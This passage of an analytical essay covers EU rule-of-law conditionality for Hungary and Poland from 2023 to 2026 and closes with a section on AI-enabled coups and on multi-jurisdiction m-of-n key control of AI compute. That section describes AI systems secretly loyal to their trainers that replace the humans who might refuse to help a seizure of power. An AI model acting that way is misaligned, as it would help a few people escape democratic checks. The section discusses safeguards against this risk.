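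The same overlap limited an attempt by Orbán's government to move frozen money to new purposes during a budget review. Some members of the European Parliament worried that the transfer would bypass the freeze. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews that Hungary would not receive the transferred money because it still did not meet the condition on academic freedom (*EU to release €545 million of frozen funds for Hungary*).

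Under the conditionality regulation, suspended commitments are permanently lost if the Council has not released them by the end of the second year after the year they were suspended. Hungary lost about €1 billion this way at the end of 2024. By October 2026, expiry and reallocation had reduced the €6.3 billion originally suspended to €4.2 billion, according to Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026).

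Orbán's government tried to meet some of the conditions. Hungary set up an Integrity Authority in 2022 to oversee the spending of EU money. It also amended the law on the trusts and, on 2 December 2024, asked the Commission to end the ban on them. The Commission found the changes insufficient and kept the ban.

### The 2026 releases and what remains blocked

Péter Magyar had promised voters that he would recover the withheld money. On 29 May 2026, weeks after taking office, he and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced an agreement on €16.4 billion. According to Euronews' *Hungary says it has met all conditions* (2026), €10 billion of this is from the recovery fund and €6.4 billion is regional money. Orbán had refused to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Magyar applied for Hungary to join it on the day of the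 announcement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms*.

The recovery fund was about to close, so Hungary had only a few months to carry out reforms that other states had spread over years. It submitted a single request for the whole amount on 30 September, the last possible day. On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of 127 measures. Gândul's *Comisia Europeană a aprobat deblocarea celor 10 miliarde de euro din PNRR* describes this as clearance, which is more accurate than HotNews.ro's *Fondurile PNRR integrale ale Ungariei, de 10.000.000.000 de euro, deblocate*, which calls it a payment. Hungary had two more months to finish the last measure, a report on how well its tax rules work. A Commission official expected any loss to be minimal.

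The regional money went through a separate process. Hungary notified the Commission of its anti-corruption reforms on 9 September, and two weeks later the Commission proposed lifting the 2022 measures. It credited Hungary with a new system of asset declarations and wider judicial review of prosecutors' decisions, among other changes, according to WAM's *European Commission proposes lifting 2022 measures against Hungary* (2026). Hungary also gave the Integrity Authority more powers and better access to data. The authority still needed these changes four years after its creation, which suggests the original version was weak. On 13 October the Council agreed to lift the measures.

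Of the €6.4 billion in regional money announced in May, €4.2 billion was released in October and about €2.2 billion remained blocked over academic freedom, so this part of the agreement was still unfulfilled. Racz (2026), in *€16.4bn of EU funds to Hungary now conditionally unblocked*, counted €17.6 billion as blocked before the May agreement, which therefore left out about €1.2 billion. Most of that is probably the smaller amounts that Portfolio lists as withheld over the child protection law, asylum rules and some social-policy conditions.

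### What the 2023 judicial reform changed

Hungary's parliament passed the judicial reform in May 2023. Its main purpose was to strengthen the National Judicial Council against the president of the National Judicial Office. Since 2012 the council had been able to do little more than observe and object. The reform gave it a binding say over several of the president's decisions, such as cancelling a competition for a judgeship. The council also had to approve the eligibility of candidates to lead the office or the Curia. It received legal personality and its own budget, so it no longer depended for money on the office it monitored.

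The reform also removed two threats to judges in ordinary cases. Public authorities could no longer challenge final judgments against them in the Constitutional Court. The Curia could no longer review whether a judge had been right to refer a question to the EU Court, a power that had discouraged judges from making referrals.

These were real improvements, and the Venice Commission had asked for stronger controls on the National Judicial Office more than ten years earlier. But they did not undo the personnel changes of those years. None of the conditions required Hungary to reinstate anyone, and the Curia president parliament had elected in 2020 stayed in office.

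The last open item was how the Curia assigned cases to judges. In December 2023 the government changed the rules so that, in Portfolio's words, the system was "free of human interference". Weeks later the Curia dissolved András Kovács's panel, which automatic allocation does not prevent. The Commission could have noticed this more easily if it had waited to see the new rules in use.

### Parliament's challenge to the release

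The European Parliament sued the Commission on 25 March 2024 (C-225/24), asking the EU Court to annul the December 2023 decision. It alleged, among other things, that the Commission had made errors in assessing the reforms, failed to give reasons and misused its powers.

At a hearing in October 2025, the Commission argued that it had been obliged to release the money because Hungary had completed the technical steps set out in advance. Parliament's lawyers answered that the Commission should also have considered the wider state of the rule of law in Hungary, according to Adevărul's *Ungaria riscă să returneze 10 miliarde de euro către UE*.

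The Commission had a good point. If a government does what the EU has asked and still receives nothing because of something else, it has no reason to comply next time. But this defence works only if Hungary had in fact done what the Commission asked, and Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta concluded on 12 February 2026 that the Commission had not established this. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026) sets out her objections:

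- The Commission released the money before the required laws were in force or courts were applying them.
- It did not properly assess the reforms on the Curia's independence, on judicial appointments of Constitutional Court members and on references to the EU Court.
- It did not deal adequately with other legislation that could undermine or offset the reforms.
- It gave no explanation for departing from the conditions it had set in 2022.

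The last objection is especially serious because the Commission never published its decision, as eucrim's *Spotlight AG* notes. Ćapeta wrote that the Commission owed an explanation to EU citizens as well as to Hungary because it was handing out public money. She proposed annulling the decision but rejecting the claim of misuse of powers, which she thought Parliament had not sufficiently supported.

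Her opinion does not bind the EU Court, which had not ruled by late November 2026. If the judges agree with her, Hungary may have to return money. René Repasi, a German member of Parliament and law professor, told Politico that if Hungary refused, the Commission could deduct the money from other payments. Magyar's government would then lose money because of a release that Orbán's government obtained. The Commission might avoid that by adopting a new decision with proper reasons, since Hungary has changed its laws again. It is unclear, though, whether a new decision could cover payments already made.

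A judgment in Parliament's favour would still require the Commission, in later cases, to show that a reform was working before releasing money, and would let outsiders check its reasoning.

### Was the money traded for votes on Ukraine?

On 14 December 2023, the day after the release, EU leaders had to decide whether to open membership negotiations with Ukraine. The decision required unanimity, and Orbán had threatened to block it. He left the room, and the other 26 leaders agreed without him. Casert reports in *EU parliament opens a court case over the decision to release funds* that members of the European Parliament from several groups called the release "a mere bargaining chip". Daniel Freund, a German Green member and long-standing critic of Orbán, makes the same accusation in *EU Advocate General* (2026).

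The timing is suspicious. According to Portfolio, the law on case allocation appeared in Hungary's official gazette on 13 December, the government informed the Commission by letter in the early afternoon, and the Commission confirmed the release of the funds shortly after 17:30. Those few hours were too short for anyone to examine how the law worked in practice.

The Commission has consistently denied any trade. In March 2024 it said it had "acted in full compliance with EU law" (De La Feld 2024, *European Parliament will take the Eu Commission to court*). After Ćapeta's opinion it repeated that it had based the decision on a thorough assessment of Hungary's reforms (Radio Tavisupleba, *ევროკავშირმა 10 მილიარდ ევროს შეცდომით მოუხსნა გაყინვა და უნგრეთს გადაურიცხა*). The timeline partly supports the Commission, whose assessment began before the day of the decision. Hungary's parliament had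 passed most of the reform seven months before the decision, and officials from both sides had been discussing the remaining points since then.

Orbán's conduct at the summit also leaves it unclear whether he traded his cooperation for budget money. He let the membership talks go ahead, but on the same night he vetoed €50 billion in aid for Ukraine, and he dropped that veto only in February 2024. If there was a deal, it secured only part of his cooperation.

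To prove misuse of powers, Parliament would have to show that the Commission acted mainly for a purpose other than the official one. A coincidence of dates is weak evidence of that, so Ćapeta's view on this point is reasonable. The summit most likely affected when the Commission decided and how closely it looked at the last reforms, but there is no public evidence of an explicit deal.

A more open exchange had taken place a year earlier, in December 2022, when Hungary was blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and an EU law on minimum corporate tax. The Commission had proposed suspending 65 per cent of the funding for the three regional programmes, or about €7.5 billion. The governments settled these questions together. Hungary gave up both vetoes, while the Council reduced the suspension to 55 per cent and approved Hungary's recovery plan just before a deadline after which Hungary would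 have lost most of the grants. The Council could defend the lower figure by pointing to reforms Hungary had begun, but ministers had negotiated it while Hungary was blocking other EU decisions.

Orbán's side made the opposite complaint about the same connection. In February 2026 his adviser Balázs Orbán (no relation) accused Brussels of using legal instruments to blackmail Hungary over its opposition to Ukraine's membership. Both accusations are hard to answer as long as the Commission can release billions without publishing its reasons, because those who dislike a payment or a refusal can doubt that the decision was purely legal.

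### The universities' lawsuit

The ban on new commitments with the trusts excluded 21 universities from new funding under Erasmus+, the EU's student exchange programme, and Horizon Europe, its research programme. These universities had about 60 per cent of Hungary's students and academic staff. The Council feared conflicts of interest in the use of EU money because the government had put many of its own politicians on the trusts' boards, often for indefinite terms.

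Six of the universities sued, arguing that the Council was interfering in education. The General Court dismissed their actions on 30 September 2026, holding that the Council had used its power over the budget, according to Infostart's *Kekva* (2026). The judges also held that the Council could withhold money without proving that a particular university had done anything wrong, because the risk came from the way the government had organised the whole system.

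European Law Blog welcomes the ruling because the judges insisted that conditionality is a legal instrument "rather than political" and fully reviewed the Council's decision. It also points out that the students and researchers lost their grants although they had not designed the trusts and could not abolish them. The regulation requires a government to keep paying the final recipients of EU programmes it manages, but they then depend on a state the EU has just declared unfit to handle the money. The requirement also does not help recipients of programmes that Brussels runs directly.

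This problem is hard to solve because the government has much less reason to change if the EU protects everyone in the country from the effects. The universities regained access two weeks after losing in court, when the Council lifted the measures. By then the ban had lasted almost four years.

### Poland's release in 2024

Poland's recovery plan also made payment depend on reforms to the disciplinary system for judges. An independent court had to replace the Disciplinary Chamber, and judges whom the chamber had punished had to get a new hearing. The plan did not require Poland to change how parliament chose the National Council of the Judiciary. Four European associations of judges sued the Council of the EU in 2022 because they considered these conditions weaker than what the EU Court of Justice's judgments required. The General Court dismissed the case in June 2024, ruling that the associations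 lacked standing.

On 29 February 2024, eleven weeks after Donald Tusk's government took office, the Commission cleared the way for up to €137 billion: almost €60 billion from the recovery fund and the rest mainly from regional funds. It based the decision on the disciplinary changes, the new government's acceptance of European judgments and its plan for further reform. The main reform laws had still not been enacted, and the president could veto them.

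The release gave the new government a quick success and money it badly wanted. The Commission could say that Poland had met the milestones as written, but the decision was generous, since a promise of future legislation would not count as compliance under the standard that Ćapeta later proposed for Hungary. By the time the president blocked the main repair bill, the Commission had given up most of its financial leverage over Poland. That leverage would not have moved him much, because he belonged to the camp that had passed the disputed laws.

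### Compared with the daily fines

The money the EU released to Poland in February 2024 was roughly 250 times the €556.5 million in daily fines Poland had incurred over its judges. Even the €1 billion that Hungary permanently lost at the end of 2024 was almost twice Poland's fines.

Releasing withheld money also rewards compliance in a way that ending a fine does not. When a state meets a funding condition, it receives a large sum at once, which ministers can present at home as an achievement. A state that stops breaking the law only avoids further fines and does not get back what it has already paid.

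But the amount of money at stake was not the only thing that decided whether Hungary complied. On asylum, it faced both fines and withheld funds. In 2024 the EU Court ordered it to pay €200 million plus €1 million a day, and the EU was already blocking regional money over asylum. Hungary did not pay the €200 million, so the Commission planned to deduct it from future payments (Krone's *Schlepper-Freilassungen*). Orbán kept the policy, which was popular with his voters. He also kept control of the university trusts and resisted serious checks on corruption, although these cost him access to much more money than the asylum dispute did. On the courts, he conceded enough to satisfy the Commission but kept the people he had installed. Withholding money secured changes his government could accept, but it did not get him to give up the sources of his power.

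### The proposed rules for 2028–2034

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of almost €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. Each state would have a single national plan combining regional and farm money, and would receive payments as it reached agreed milestones, much as in the recovery fund. Respect for the Charter and the rule of law would be a condition throughout the plan's life. The conditionality regulation would also continue to apply.

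Redirecting the money a state loses over the rule of law would solve part of the universities' problem. The EU could move it to programmes that Brussels runs directly, including support for civil society and democracy, and some of it might then still reach people in the country concerned. At present, expired commitments lapse. A European Law Blog post recommends that the negotiators reduce the harm to students and researchers but keep the power to act against systemic breaches, even where no individual recipient has done wrong.

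The proposal would extend financial pressure to farm subsidies, which matter a great deal in countries such as Poland and Hungary. The Commission would also have more to negotiate with each government and more decisions to make like that of December 2023. It would therefore be worth writing Ćapeta's safeguards into the new rules, whatever the EU Court decides. Under them, the Commission would release money only once reforms were in use, and would publish its reasons for each release.

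The governments can adopt the detailed funding rules by qualified majority, together with Parliament, but every government must agree to the regulation that sets the overall size of the seven-year budget. So any government that fears the new conditions can threaten to veto the budget until the others soften them, as Hungary and Poland did in 2020.

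## After the changes of government in Poland and Hungary, 2023–2026

Voters removed both governments before the EU had agreed on those rules. Law and Justice lost its majority in the Polish parliament in October 2023, and Fidesz lost power in Hungary in April 2026. Both new governments promised to obey European judgments. But the old governments had appointed their own people to courts and other offices for long fixed terms that did not end with the elections.

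### Did outside pressure help end the two governments?

Sanctions could affect an election in either direction. Voters may blame a government that has cost the country money, or rally behind it against foreign interference. Orbán's side hoped for the second reaction when it accused Brussels of blackmail. The constitutional scholar Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*, gives the results of the last two elections:

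| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 69.6% | 79% |
| Fidesz, share of votes | 54% | 38% |
| Fidesz, share of seats | 67.8% | 26% |
| Main opponent, share of votes | 37% | 54% |
| Main opponent, share of seats | 28% | 70% |

Fidesz won the 2022 election before the Council had suspended any money, and lost after more than three years of frozen funds. If voters did rally behind Orbán, too few did so to keep him in office.

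It is harder to say whether the freeze cost him votes. Fidesz's share of all eligible voters fell from roughly 38 to 30 per cent, while its main opponent's rose from roughly 26 to 43. The opposition gained more than twice as much as Fidesz lost, largely because more people voted.

One explanation of the defeat is that Orbán's government kept its allies loyal with public contracts, relied heavily on EU money to do so, and lost their support once the money stopped. Consistent with this, *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) describes the economy Péter Magyar took over as in "dire straits", particularly public spending and health care.

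But the money never stopped completely, since the European Commission made €10.2 billion available in December 2023. There are also good rival explanations for the election result. Fidesz faced a coalition of parties in 2022, but in 2026 it faced a single new party whose leader came from Orbán's own circle. By then Fidesz had been in office for 16 years and had a reputation for corruption. A weak economy would have hurt it even without the freeze. Election totals cannot show how much each cause mattered, because the same voters were reacting to all of them at once.

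The freeze did help the opposition in one visible way, by letting Magyar promise voters billions of euros that Orbán could not obtain without giving up some of his control. That does not prove the promise decided many votes.

The Polish evidence is even weaker. Law and Justice won more votes than any other party in 2023 but lost power because its opponents together had a majority. In June 2025, about 15 months after the EU released Poland's money, voters elected as president Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported. If the freezing of funds had turned Poles against the party, the effect did not last long.

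### How presidents blocked repair in Poland

Donald Tusk's coalition could pass laws but needed the president to sign them. Andrzej Duda, who had signed the disputed laws of 2017, held the office until August 2025, when Karol Nawrocki succeeded him. Overriding a veto takes three-fifths of the votes in the Sejm, the lower house, and the coalition had fewer. The president can also send a bill to the Constitutional Tribunal before signing it. Law and Justice had chosen the Tribunal's judges, so a president could expect them to block a reform he preferred not to veto.

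The hardest question was what to do about judges whom the politically controlled National Council of the Judiciary had proposed. Some had been deciding cases for seven years. A law removing all of them would resemble the collective dismissals that European bodies had condemned, but leaving them all in place would mean accepting appointments that both European courts had found defective.

The Polish government drafted a law on the status of judges appointed or promoted between 2018 and 2025. The Council of Europe's constitutional experts issued an urgent joint opinion on the draft on 27 February 2026 (Venice Commission's *Poland* (2026)). They formally adopted the opinion a week later, after a debate that members called "unusually lengthy", according to Polskie Radio's *Venice Commission formally adopts opinion on Poland's 'neo-judge' legislation* (2026). The deputy justice minister and an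 adviser to Nawrocki both went to Venice for the session, so both camps evidently thought the opinion mattered.

### The dispute over the judges' oaths

The coalition could change the Constitutional Tribunal without a new law, because the Sejm alone elects its judges, but for a long time it chose not to. In 300Polityka's *Bogucki* (2026), Zbigniew Bogucki, the head of Nawrocki's office, accuses the coalition of leaving seats empty for more than 15 months to paralyse the Tribunal. The accusation is partly fair. Tusk's allies had reason not to lend their authority to a captured court, but parliament had a duty to fill the seats, and the delay later gave the president an argument.

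When the Sejm elected six new judges in March 2026, Law and Justice objected that the Sejm should have nominated them individually and had ignored the 30-day period for proposing candidates, according to XYZ's *Constitutional Tribunal at a crossroads*.

Nawrocki decided on 1 April to swear in only Magdalena Bentkowska and Dariusz Szostek. Bogucki defended the decision by saying that only two of the seats had become vacant since Nawrocki took office (300Polityka's *Dlaczego prezydent przyjął ślubowania tylko od 2 sędziów TK* (2026)). The president's office also said it was still checking whether the Sejm had properly elected the other four, and that two new judges were enough for the Tribunal to function. The government replied that the president has no right to choose among the judges parliament has elected (ConstitutionNet's *Poland's parliament plans to swear in judges after president's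 delay*).

Neither of the president's reasons is convincing. If he could swear in judges only for seats that fell vacant during his term, nobody could ever fill the four that fell vacant earlier. The Sejm had elected all six judges in the same way, so a defect in the procedure would have disqualified Bentkowska and Szostek too.

The government's solution had its own legal weakness. The other four judges took their oaths before the Sejm's speaker, Włodzimierz Czarzasty. Brussels Signal's *Polish ruling majority defies President taking oath of office from disputed judges* (2026) points out that the law requires an oath before the president and mentions no alternative. Bogucki had said in advance that an oath before the speaker, a mayor or a notary would not count.

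On 12 May the Tribunal endorsed Nawrocki's refusal in a ruling on the provisions that oblige a president to accept the oath (Notes from Poland), so a captured court was deciding who could join it. In July Nawrocki swore in another judge, Sławomir Patyra, who used the occasion to criticise him for not inviting the other four (Polskie Radio, *New Polish Constitutional Tribunal judge takes oath amid ongoing row*, 2026).

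### The Venice Commission's opinion on the oaths

The Parliamentary Assembly's monitoring committee asked the Venice Commission on 29 June for an opinion on the president's powers over oaths and other judicial appointments. The Commission adopted it on 9 October. It accepted that the oath itself is important but called the president's part in it mainly ceremonial. The procedure must not give him a role in choosing judges that the constitution does not give him. 24Kurier quotes the recommendations:

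1. The president should accept the oaths of judges elected by the Sejm without delay, and should not claim a right to review their election.
2. If he refuses or delays, Poland should allow judges to take the oath without him. They must still use the prescribed wording, someone must verify the oath, and the president must receive it.
3. When a president refuses to appoint other judges, the candidates need effective protection against arbitrary decisions, including access to a court.

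The second recommendation is that Poland permit an oath much like the one the four judges had attempted in April, but writing that into law would require Nawrocki's signature. The third would help candidates for the ordinary courts, whom a president could otherwise reject without giving a reason.

The opinion came six months after the refusal. It supported the four judges' claim to their seats but did not address how one of them took over the Tribunal's presidency three weeks later.

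### Hungary's Seventeenth Amendment

Magyar's Tisza party had 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, the Czech site Volný reported, so unlike Tusk, it could amend the constitution alone. It still had to deal with President Tamás Sulyok, an ally of Orbán who could send new laws to the Constitutional Court. Péter Polt, Hungary's chief prosecutor from 2010 to 2025, headed that court. Magyar had good reason to expect trouble, having watched two Polish presidents obstruct reform.

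He repeatedly called on Sulyok to resign. On 29 May Sulyok asked the Venice Commission to assess the dispute, according to Infostart. On 11 June he also asked the Constitutional Court to interpret the rules on amending the constitution, because he feared amendments written for particular people. Seven judges then declared a personal conflict of interest. That left too few judges to decide the case, so Polt took it off the agenda (Balaton Zeitung's *Präsident akzeptiert Entscheidung des Verfassungsgerichts*).

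A Venice Commission delegation met both Sulyok and Magyar in Budapest on 2 July. Sulyok's questions included whether a state may remove its president for political reasons and whether it may pass a law for one person, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Abszolút önkény* (2026). Parliament adopted the Seventeenth Amendment on 13 July, before receiving the answers.

The same day, Sulyok's office announced that the Venice Commission had dropped the urgent procedure and would consider his questions in October (Népszava's *A Velencei Bizottság a korábban jelzett sürgős helyett csak rendes eljárási menetben* (2026)). An urgent opinion could no longer have changed the text, but it might still have influenced whether Sulyok signed it. He signed on 18 July, and his term ended a day or two later.

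### Five judges removed on two grounds

The amendment restored a maximum age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which ended the terms of four of them on 1 September. Some accounts therefore mention four judges. A fifth, the former defence minister Csaba Hende, had already lost his seat in July for a different reason.

| Judge | Joined the court | End of 12-year term | Ground for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
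| Péter Polt, president of the court | 2025 | 2037 | Age |
| Mária Haszonicsné Ádám | 2023 | 2035 | Age |
| Zoltán Lomnici | 2023 | 2035 | Age |
| Miklós Juhász | 2020 | 2032 | Age |
| Csaba Hende | 2025 | 2037 | No longer eligible for parliament |

Hende lost his seat on the court because two rules applied together. Under the amendment, anyone who had sat in parliament for 12 years or won a seat at three elections could not stand again. An existing law required constitutional judges to leave office once they could no longer stand for parliament. Hende had been a member of parliament for 23 years (Infostart's *Élesedett egy inaktív szabály, Hende Csaba távozik* (2026)).

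When the government presented the draft in June, Windisch still expected him to stay (*Polt Péterrel együtt négy alkotmánybírót cserél le egy csapásra a Tisza*, 2026). If the drafters had also missed the effect, a slower procedure would probably have revealed it.

Judge Ágnes Czine's 12-year term ended normally in November, although Magyar Nemzet's *Öt új alkotmánybírót választott a tiszás többség* (2026) attributes her departure to the new age rules. Judge Zoltán Márki is still on the court but will have to leave in 2030, three years early.

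Parliament gave Hende's seat to Pál Sonnevend, who later became the court's president. On 15 September, parliament elected five more judges nominated by Tisza, each by 137 votes to six. *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (ma.hu, 2026) reports that Fidesz and its ally KDNP walked out before the vote. The smaller opposition party Mi Hazánk took part, but a parliamentary committee had rejected all its candidates.

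One of the new judges is András György Kovács, the head of a Curia panel whom the Curia's president had suspended in 2024. Another, Nóra Chronowski, told the committee that she would see the annulment of a law as proof that the constitutional change had succeeded. The other nine judges on the 15-member court had joined while Fidesz governed, so the new government's choices were a minority.

Other parts of the amendment reduced political influence over the court. The judges, rather than parliament, now elect the court's president for a three-year term, and new judges serve nine years instead of 12 (Kovács 2026, *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt*). Parliament still elects the judges by a two-thirds majority, which usually forces the government to find candidates the opposition can accept, but not when one party has two-thirds of the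 seats.

### Objections to the amendment

Human rights groups that had criticised Orbán also criticised his successor. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (25 June 2026) warned that the rushed amendment could halt progress on the rule of law, and said the plans to remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court lacked due process. It accepted that repairing the institutions was a legitimate aim, but called for a fair procedure and real public consultation.

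Human Rights Watch also objected that the government was avoiding Hungary's existing procedure for holding a president to account. Under that procedure, parliament accuses the president of deliberately breaking the law, and the Constitutional Court decides the case. To use it, the government would have needed evidence of an offence and had to convince judges led by Polt.

Péter Hack, a constitutional lawyer and former liberal politician, said that no European country had removed a president in this way since the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950.

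Fidesz's wider complaint was that Tisza wrote laws against particular people. One of the new government's first bills limited prime ministers to eight years and counted all service since May 1990, so it initially excluded only Orbán. The 12-year limit for members of parliament first applies to the parliament elected in 2030. According to Magyar Nemzet, it affects half of the Fidesz–KDNP and Mi Hazánk members and nobody in Tisza's group. The limits are general and will eventually bind Tisza's politicians too, but counting past service does not hurt a new party at first.

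### The government's defence

The official explanation of the amendment answered the objections about the judges. According to that explanation, the age limit of 70 had applied from the court's foundation until 2013, when Fidesz abolished it for sitting judges as well. The hidden reason, in this account, was that several judges Fidesz had chosen alone would otherwise have had to retire before their terms ended. Restoring the limit was justified as a necessary and proportionate way to make the court independent again, which could not wait for a new constitution (ma.hu's *Lejárt az Alkotmánybíróság elnökének és három alkotmánybírónak a megbízatása* (2026)).

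That is a strong argument for having an age limit, but a weaker one for applying it to these four judges, because they all joined the court in 2020 or later and so were not among the sitting judges whom the 2013 change protected. When parliament elected them, the law entitled them to 12-year terms.

The government could answer that Fidesz had abused the lack of a limit. Polt was about 70 when he received a term that would have lasted until he was 82, and the other three were in their late sixties. Filling a constitutional court this way just before an election the ruling party might lose would seem abnormal in most democracies. Even so, parliament could have applied the limit only to new judges, as the Venice Commission had recommended for Poland's Supreme Court in 2017.

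Sulyok's removal is harder to defend than the age limit, which was at least a general rule with a long history. The provision on the president ended one man's term. András Baka had lost his post the same way, but a president holds political office and has a weaker claim than a judge to protection from politics.

Fidesz asked the Constitutional Court to strike down several parts of the amendment, including the age limit. The court refused to examine the request, mainly because it lacked jurisdiction. Such limits on reviewing constitutional amendments had helped Fidesz under Orbán.

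### The charge of double standards

The European Commission published its yearly rule-of-law report in July, days after parliament adopted the amendment. According to Világgazdaság's *Megszólalt Brüsszel a magyar jogállamiságról, Sulyok Tamás nem kapott segítséget*, the report recorded the removal of the president and of four of the court's 15 judges without criticism. The European Commission noted that parliament had acted after public consultation, while Human Rights Watch had called for real consultation three weeks earlier. The report also left out the Venice Commission's review, although it cited other Venice Commission work in the same chapter when criticising the previous government.

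Orbán's allies across Europe protested against the president's removal and a police raid on Fidesz's headquarters. Euronews' *EU far right cries foul, but Commission unfazed by Magyar's 'purgatorium'* (2026) reports that the European Commission appears broadly to support the effort to dismantle Orbán's political network.

Világgazdaság, which is critical of Brussels, argues that the EU withholds money to make disobedient countries comply and rewards governments that move closer to Brussels, even when they dismantle checks on their power. *The Rule of Law à la Carte*, from the conservative legal advocacy group ECLJ, similarly claims that the European Commission stayed silent while Tusk's government obstructed Poland's Constitutional Tribunal.

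Treating the two Hungarian governments differently can reasonably be defended. The Venice Commission had long insisted, including against Fidesz, that a rule's effect depends on the rules around it. The same reasoning can also favour Tisza, which ended government by emergency decree and joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, making the state easier to check in other ways. It also let the Constitutional Court's judges choose their own president. A person could reasonably conclude that the court was freer in October 2026 than a year earlier.

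But the European Commission would have had to make that argument and explain why it accepted the removals. It could have welcomed the reforms and still said, as Human Rights Watch did, that parliament was moving too fast and denying people a hearing. Because it said nothing about procedure, the charge of double standards is partly justified. The appearance of double standards will do more damage if the next EU budget attaches rule-of-law conditions to far more of each country's money.

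The Venice Commission is less open to the same charge. In 2026 it reviewed both a bill from Tusk's government and the conduct of the Polish president, and it took up the complaint from a Hungarian president allied with Orbán. On 29 October its delegation went to Budapest and met Fidesz politicians, who gave it a legal analysis of the amendment. János Bóka, the party's parliamentary group leader, argued that removing the president and five judges early raised serious questions about independent institutions (Gondola's *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026)).

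The Venice Commission's weakness was again delay. It had planned to adopt the opinion in October but had still not done so in late November. Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, reports that the opinion was due at the session of 11–12 December, and that the government had meanwhile asked the Commission to consider questions about writing a new constitution too. The Commission therefore had to advise parliament on what to do next as well as review what it had already done. The advice may be useful, but Sulyok had asked his question more than six months before the planned session, and Baka had been in his office since August.

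### When fixed terms protect loyalists

The protections that European bodies defended for 15 years do not depend on who appointed an official. A rule that would have kept Baka in office until 2015 would also keep Polt there until 2037. A government about to lose power can therefore appoint its allies for long terms and rely on the principle of independence to protect them. Such appointees include election officials as well as constitutional judges. A Tisza politician, Márton Melléthei-Barna, complained at a conference in November that the National Election Commission still consists of members whom Fidesz had installed for nine years, according to Portfolio's *Új választási rendszer jön, megszüntetné a győzteskompenzációt a Tisza* (2026).

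The simplest option for a new government is to wait until the terms of its predecessor's appointees expire. This respects the rules, and judges chosen by the previous government have good reason to examine a new two-thirds majority closely. But they may instead use their power to protect the politicians who appointed them. In Poland, where the coalition could not amend the constitution, waiting for the next president or vacancy meant that irregularly appointed judges kept deciding cases.

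The European courts' narrower answer is to separate unlawful appointments from partisan ones. The three Polish judges elected in December 2015 took seats that were already filled, so Poland could question their status without attacking anyone's lawful term. But Hungary's parliament had elected Polt by the required majority, and the objection to him was that he was close to Orbán. The test the Strasbourg Court developed in a case from Iceland covers appointments that broke the rules or defeated their purpose. A government could try to argue that appointing loyalists chosen by one party alone defeated the rules' purpose, but then almost every judge elected by a large majority would be at risk when that majority changed.

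A third way is to change the rules for the future and examine individual officials for misconduct. This protects those who have done nothing wrong. But it is slow, and it requires a tribunal that both sides accept, which may not exist where the old government has captured the courts.

Jaraczewski calls the removal of Sulyok and Polt a "perilous but necessary" adventure. The danger is clear from Fidesz's response when the new judges were elected in September. It called them illegitimate and said it would review the decisions after a future change of power (Portfolio's *Hamvába halt a Fidesz-KDNP bojkottja, megválasztották az új alkotmánybírákat* (2026)). If each new majority replaces its predecessor's judges, fixed terms protect judges only until the next landslide. The need for the removals is less clear. The strongest case for them is that a hostile president could have delayed laws Hungary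 needed by the end of August to obtain €10 billion from the recovery fund. That explains the hurry to remove Sulyok better than it explains the removal of all four older judges.

Sadurski writes that Magyar has decided to "fight fire with fire", and doubts that this bodes well for Hungarian democracy. He also points out that Tisza won 70 per cent of the seats with 54 per cent of the votes because the electoral system gives the winner a bonus, as it did for Fidesz in 2022.

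Tisza says it will give up some of that advantage. Melléthei-Barna personally supports abolishing "winner compensation", which gives the winning party extra seats, and wants fewer laws to require a two-thirds majority, so that later governments with smaller majorities can govern. Fruzsina Gárdos-Orosz, a state secretary at the justice ministry, agreed with him that the main problem is the lack of checks and balances. The planned constitution is supposed to contain guarantees that work under any electoral system. Abolishing winner compensation would probably protect judges better than another promise of a fixed term, because a party with 54 per cent of the votes would then find it much harder to win enough seats to rewrite the constitution alone.

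## Proposals to place control of AI compute in several jurisdictions

Even with two-thirds of the seats in parliament, Viktor Orbán needed judges, officials and police officers to carry out his decisions, and some Hungarian judges kept ruling against his government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need. A head of government or of an AI company could use AI systems to do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers who might have refused to help them seize power. The systems might be openly loyal to one leader or secretly loyal to whoever trained them, or a few people might keep the most capable models for themselves.

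Several proposals would counter this by dividing control over compute, the specialised chips on which AI systems run. Advanced models need thousands of these chips in large data centres, which are easier to find and lock than software. Some of the people able to unlock them could be external keyholders, who live abroad.

### Approval by m of n keyholders

In an m-of-n scheme, n people or bodies hold keys, and any m of them can approve an action together. A vault that opens with the keys of any two of its three managers uses a 2-of-3 scheme.

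Cryptographers can do the same with a secret number, such as the one that decrypts a file. For a 2-of-n scheme, a computer draws a straight line that crosses a graph's vertical axis at the secret number, then gives each keyholder a different point on the line. If the secret is 5 and the line rises by 3 at each step, three keyholders receive the values 8, 11 and 14 at steps one, two and three. Any two of them can redraw the line and find the 5, but one alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Higher thresholds use curves that take more points to determine, and real systems use very large numbers.

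A weakness of this method is that the machine that combines the shares then has the whole secret and could store it. In another version, each keyholder signs a request with a separate key, and the lock opens once it has counted m valid signatures. The keyholders never hand over their keys, but they have to trust the lock.

When an action needs approval from m of n keyholders, blocking it takes n − m + 1 refusals, which is five in a 3-of-7 scheme and three in a 5-of-7 scheme. A higher threshold protects better against misuse, but it also makes it easier for illness, lost keys or sabotage to stop legitimate work. Keyholders abroad have a veto only if the government cannot reach the threshold with the keyholders it can coerce at home. In a 3-of-7 scheme with three keyholders in the capital, the four abroad cannot block an action those three approve.

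### What a key could control

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A lock could protect the weights, the training of new models or the chips.

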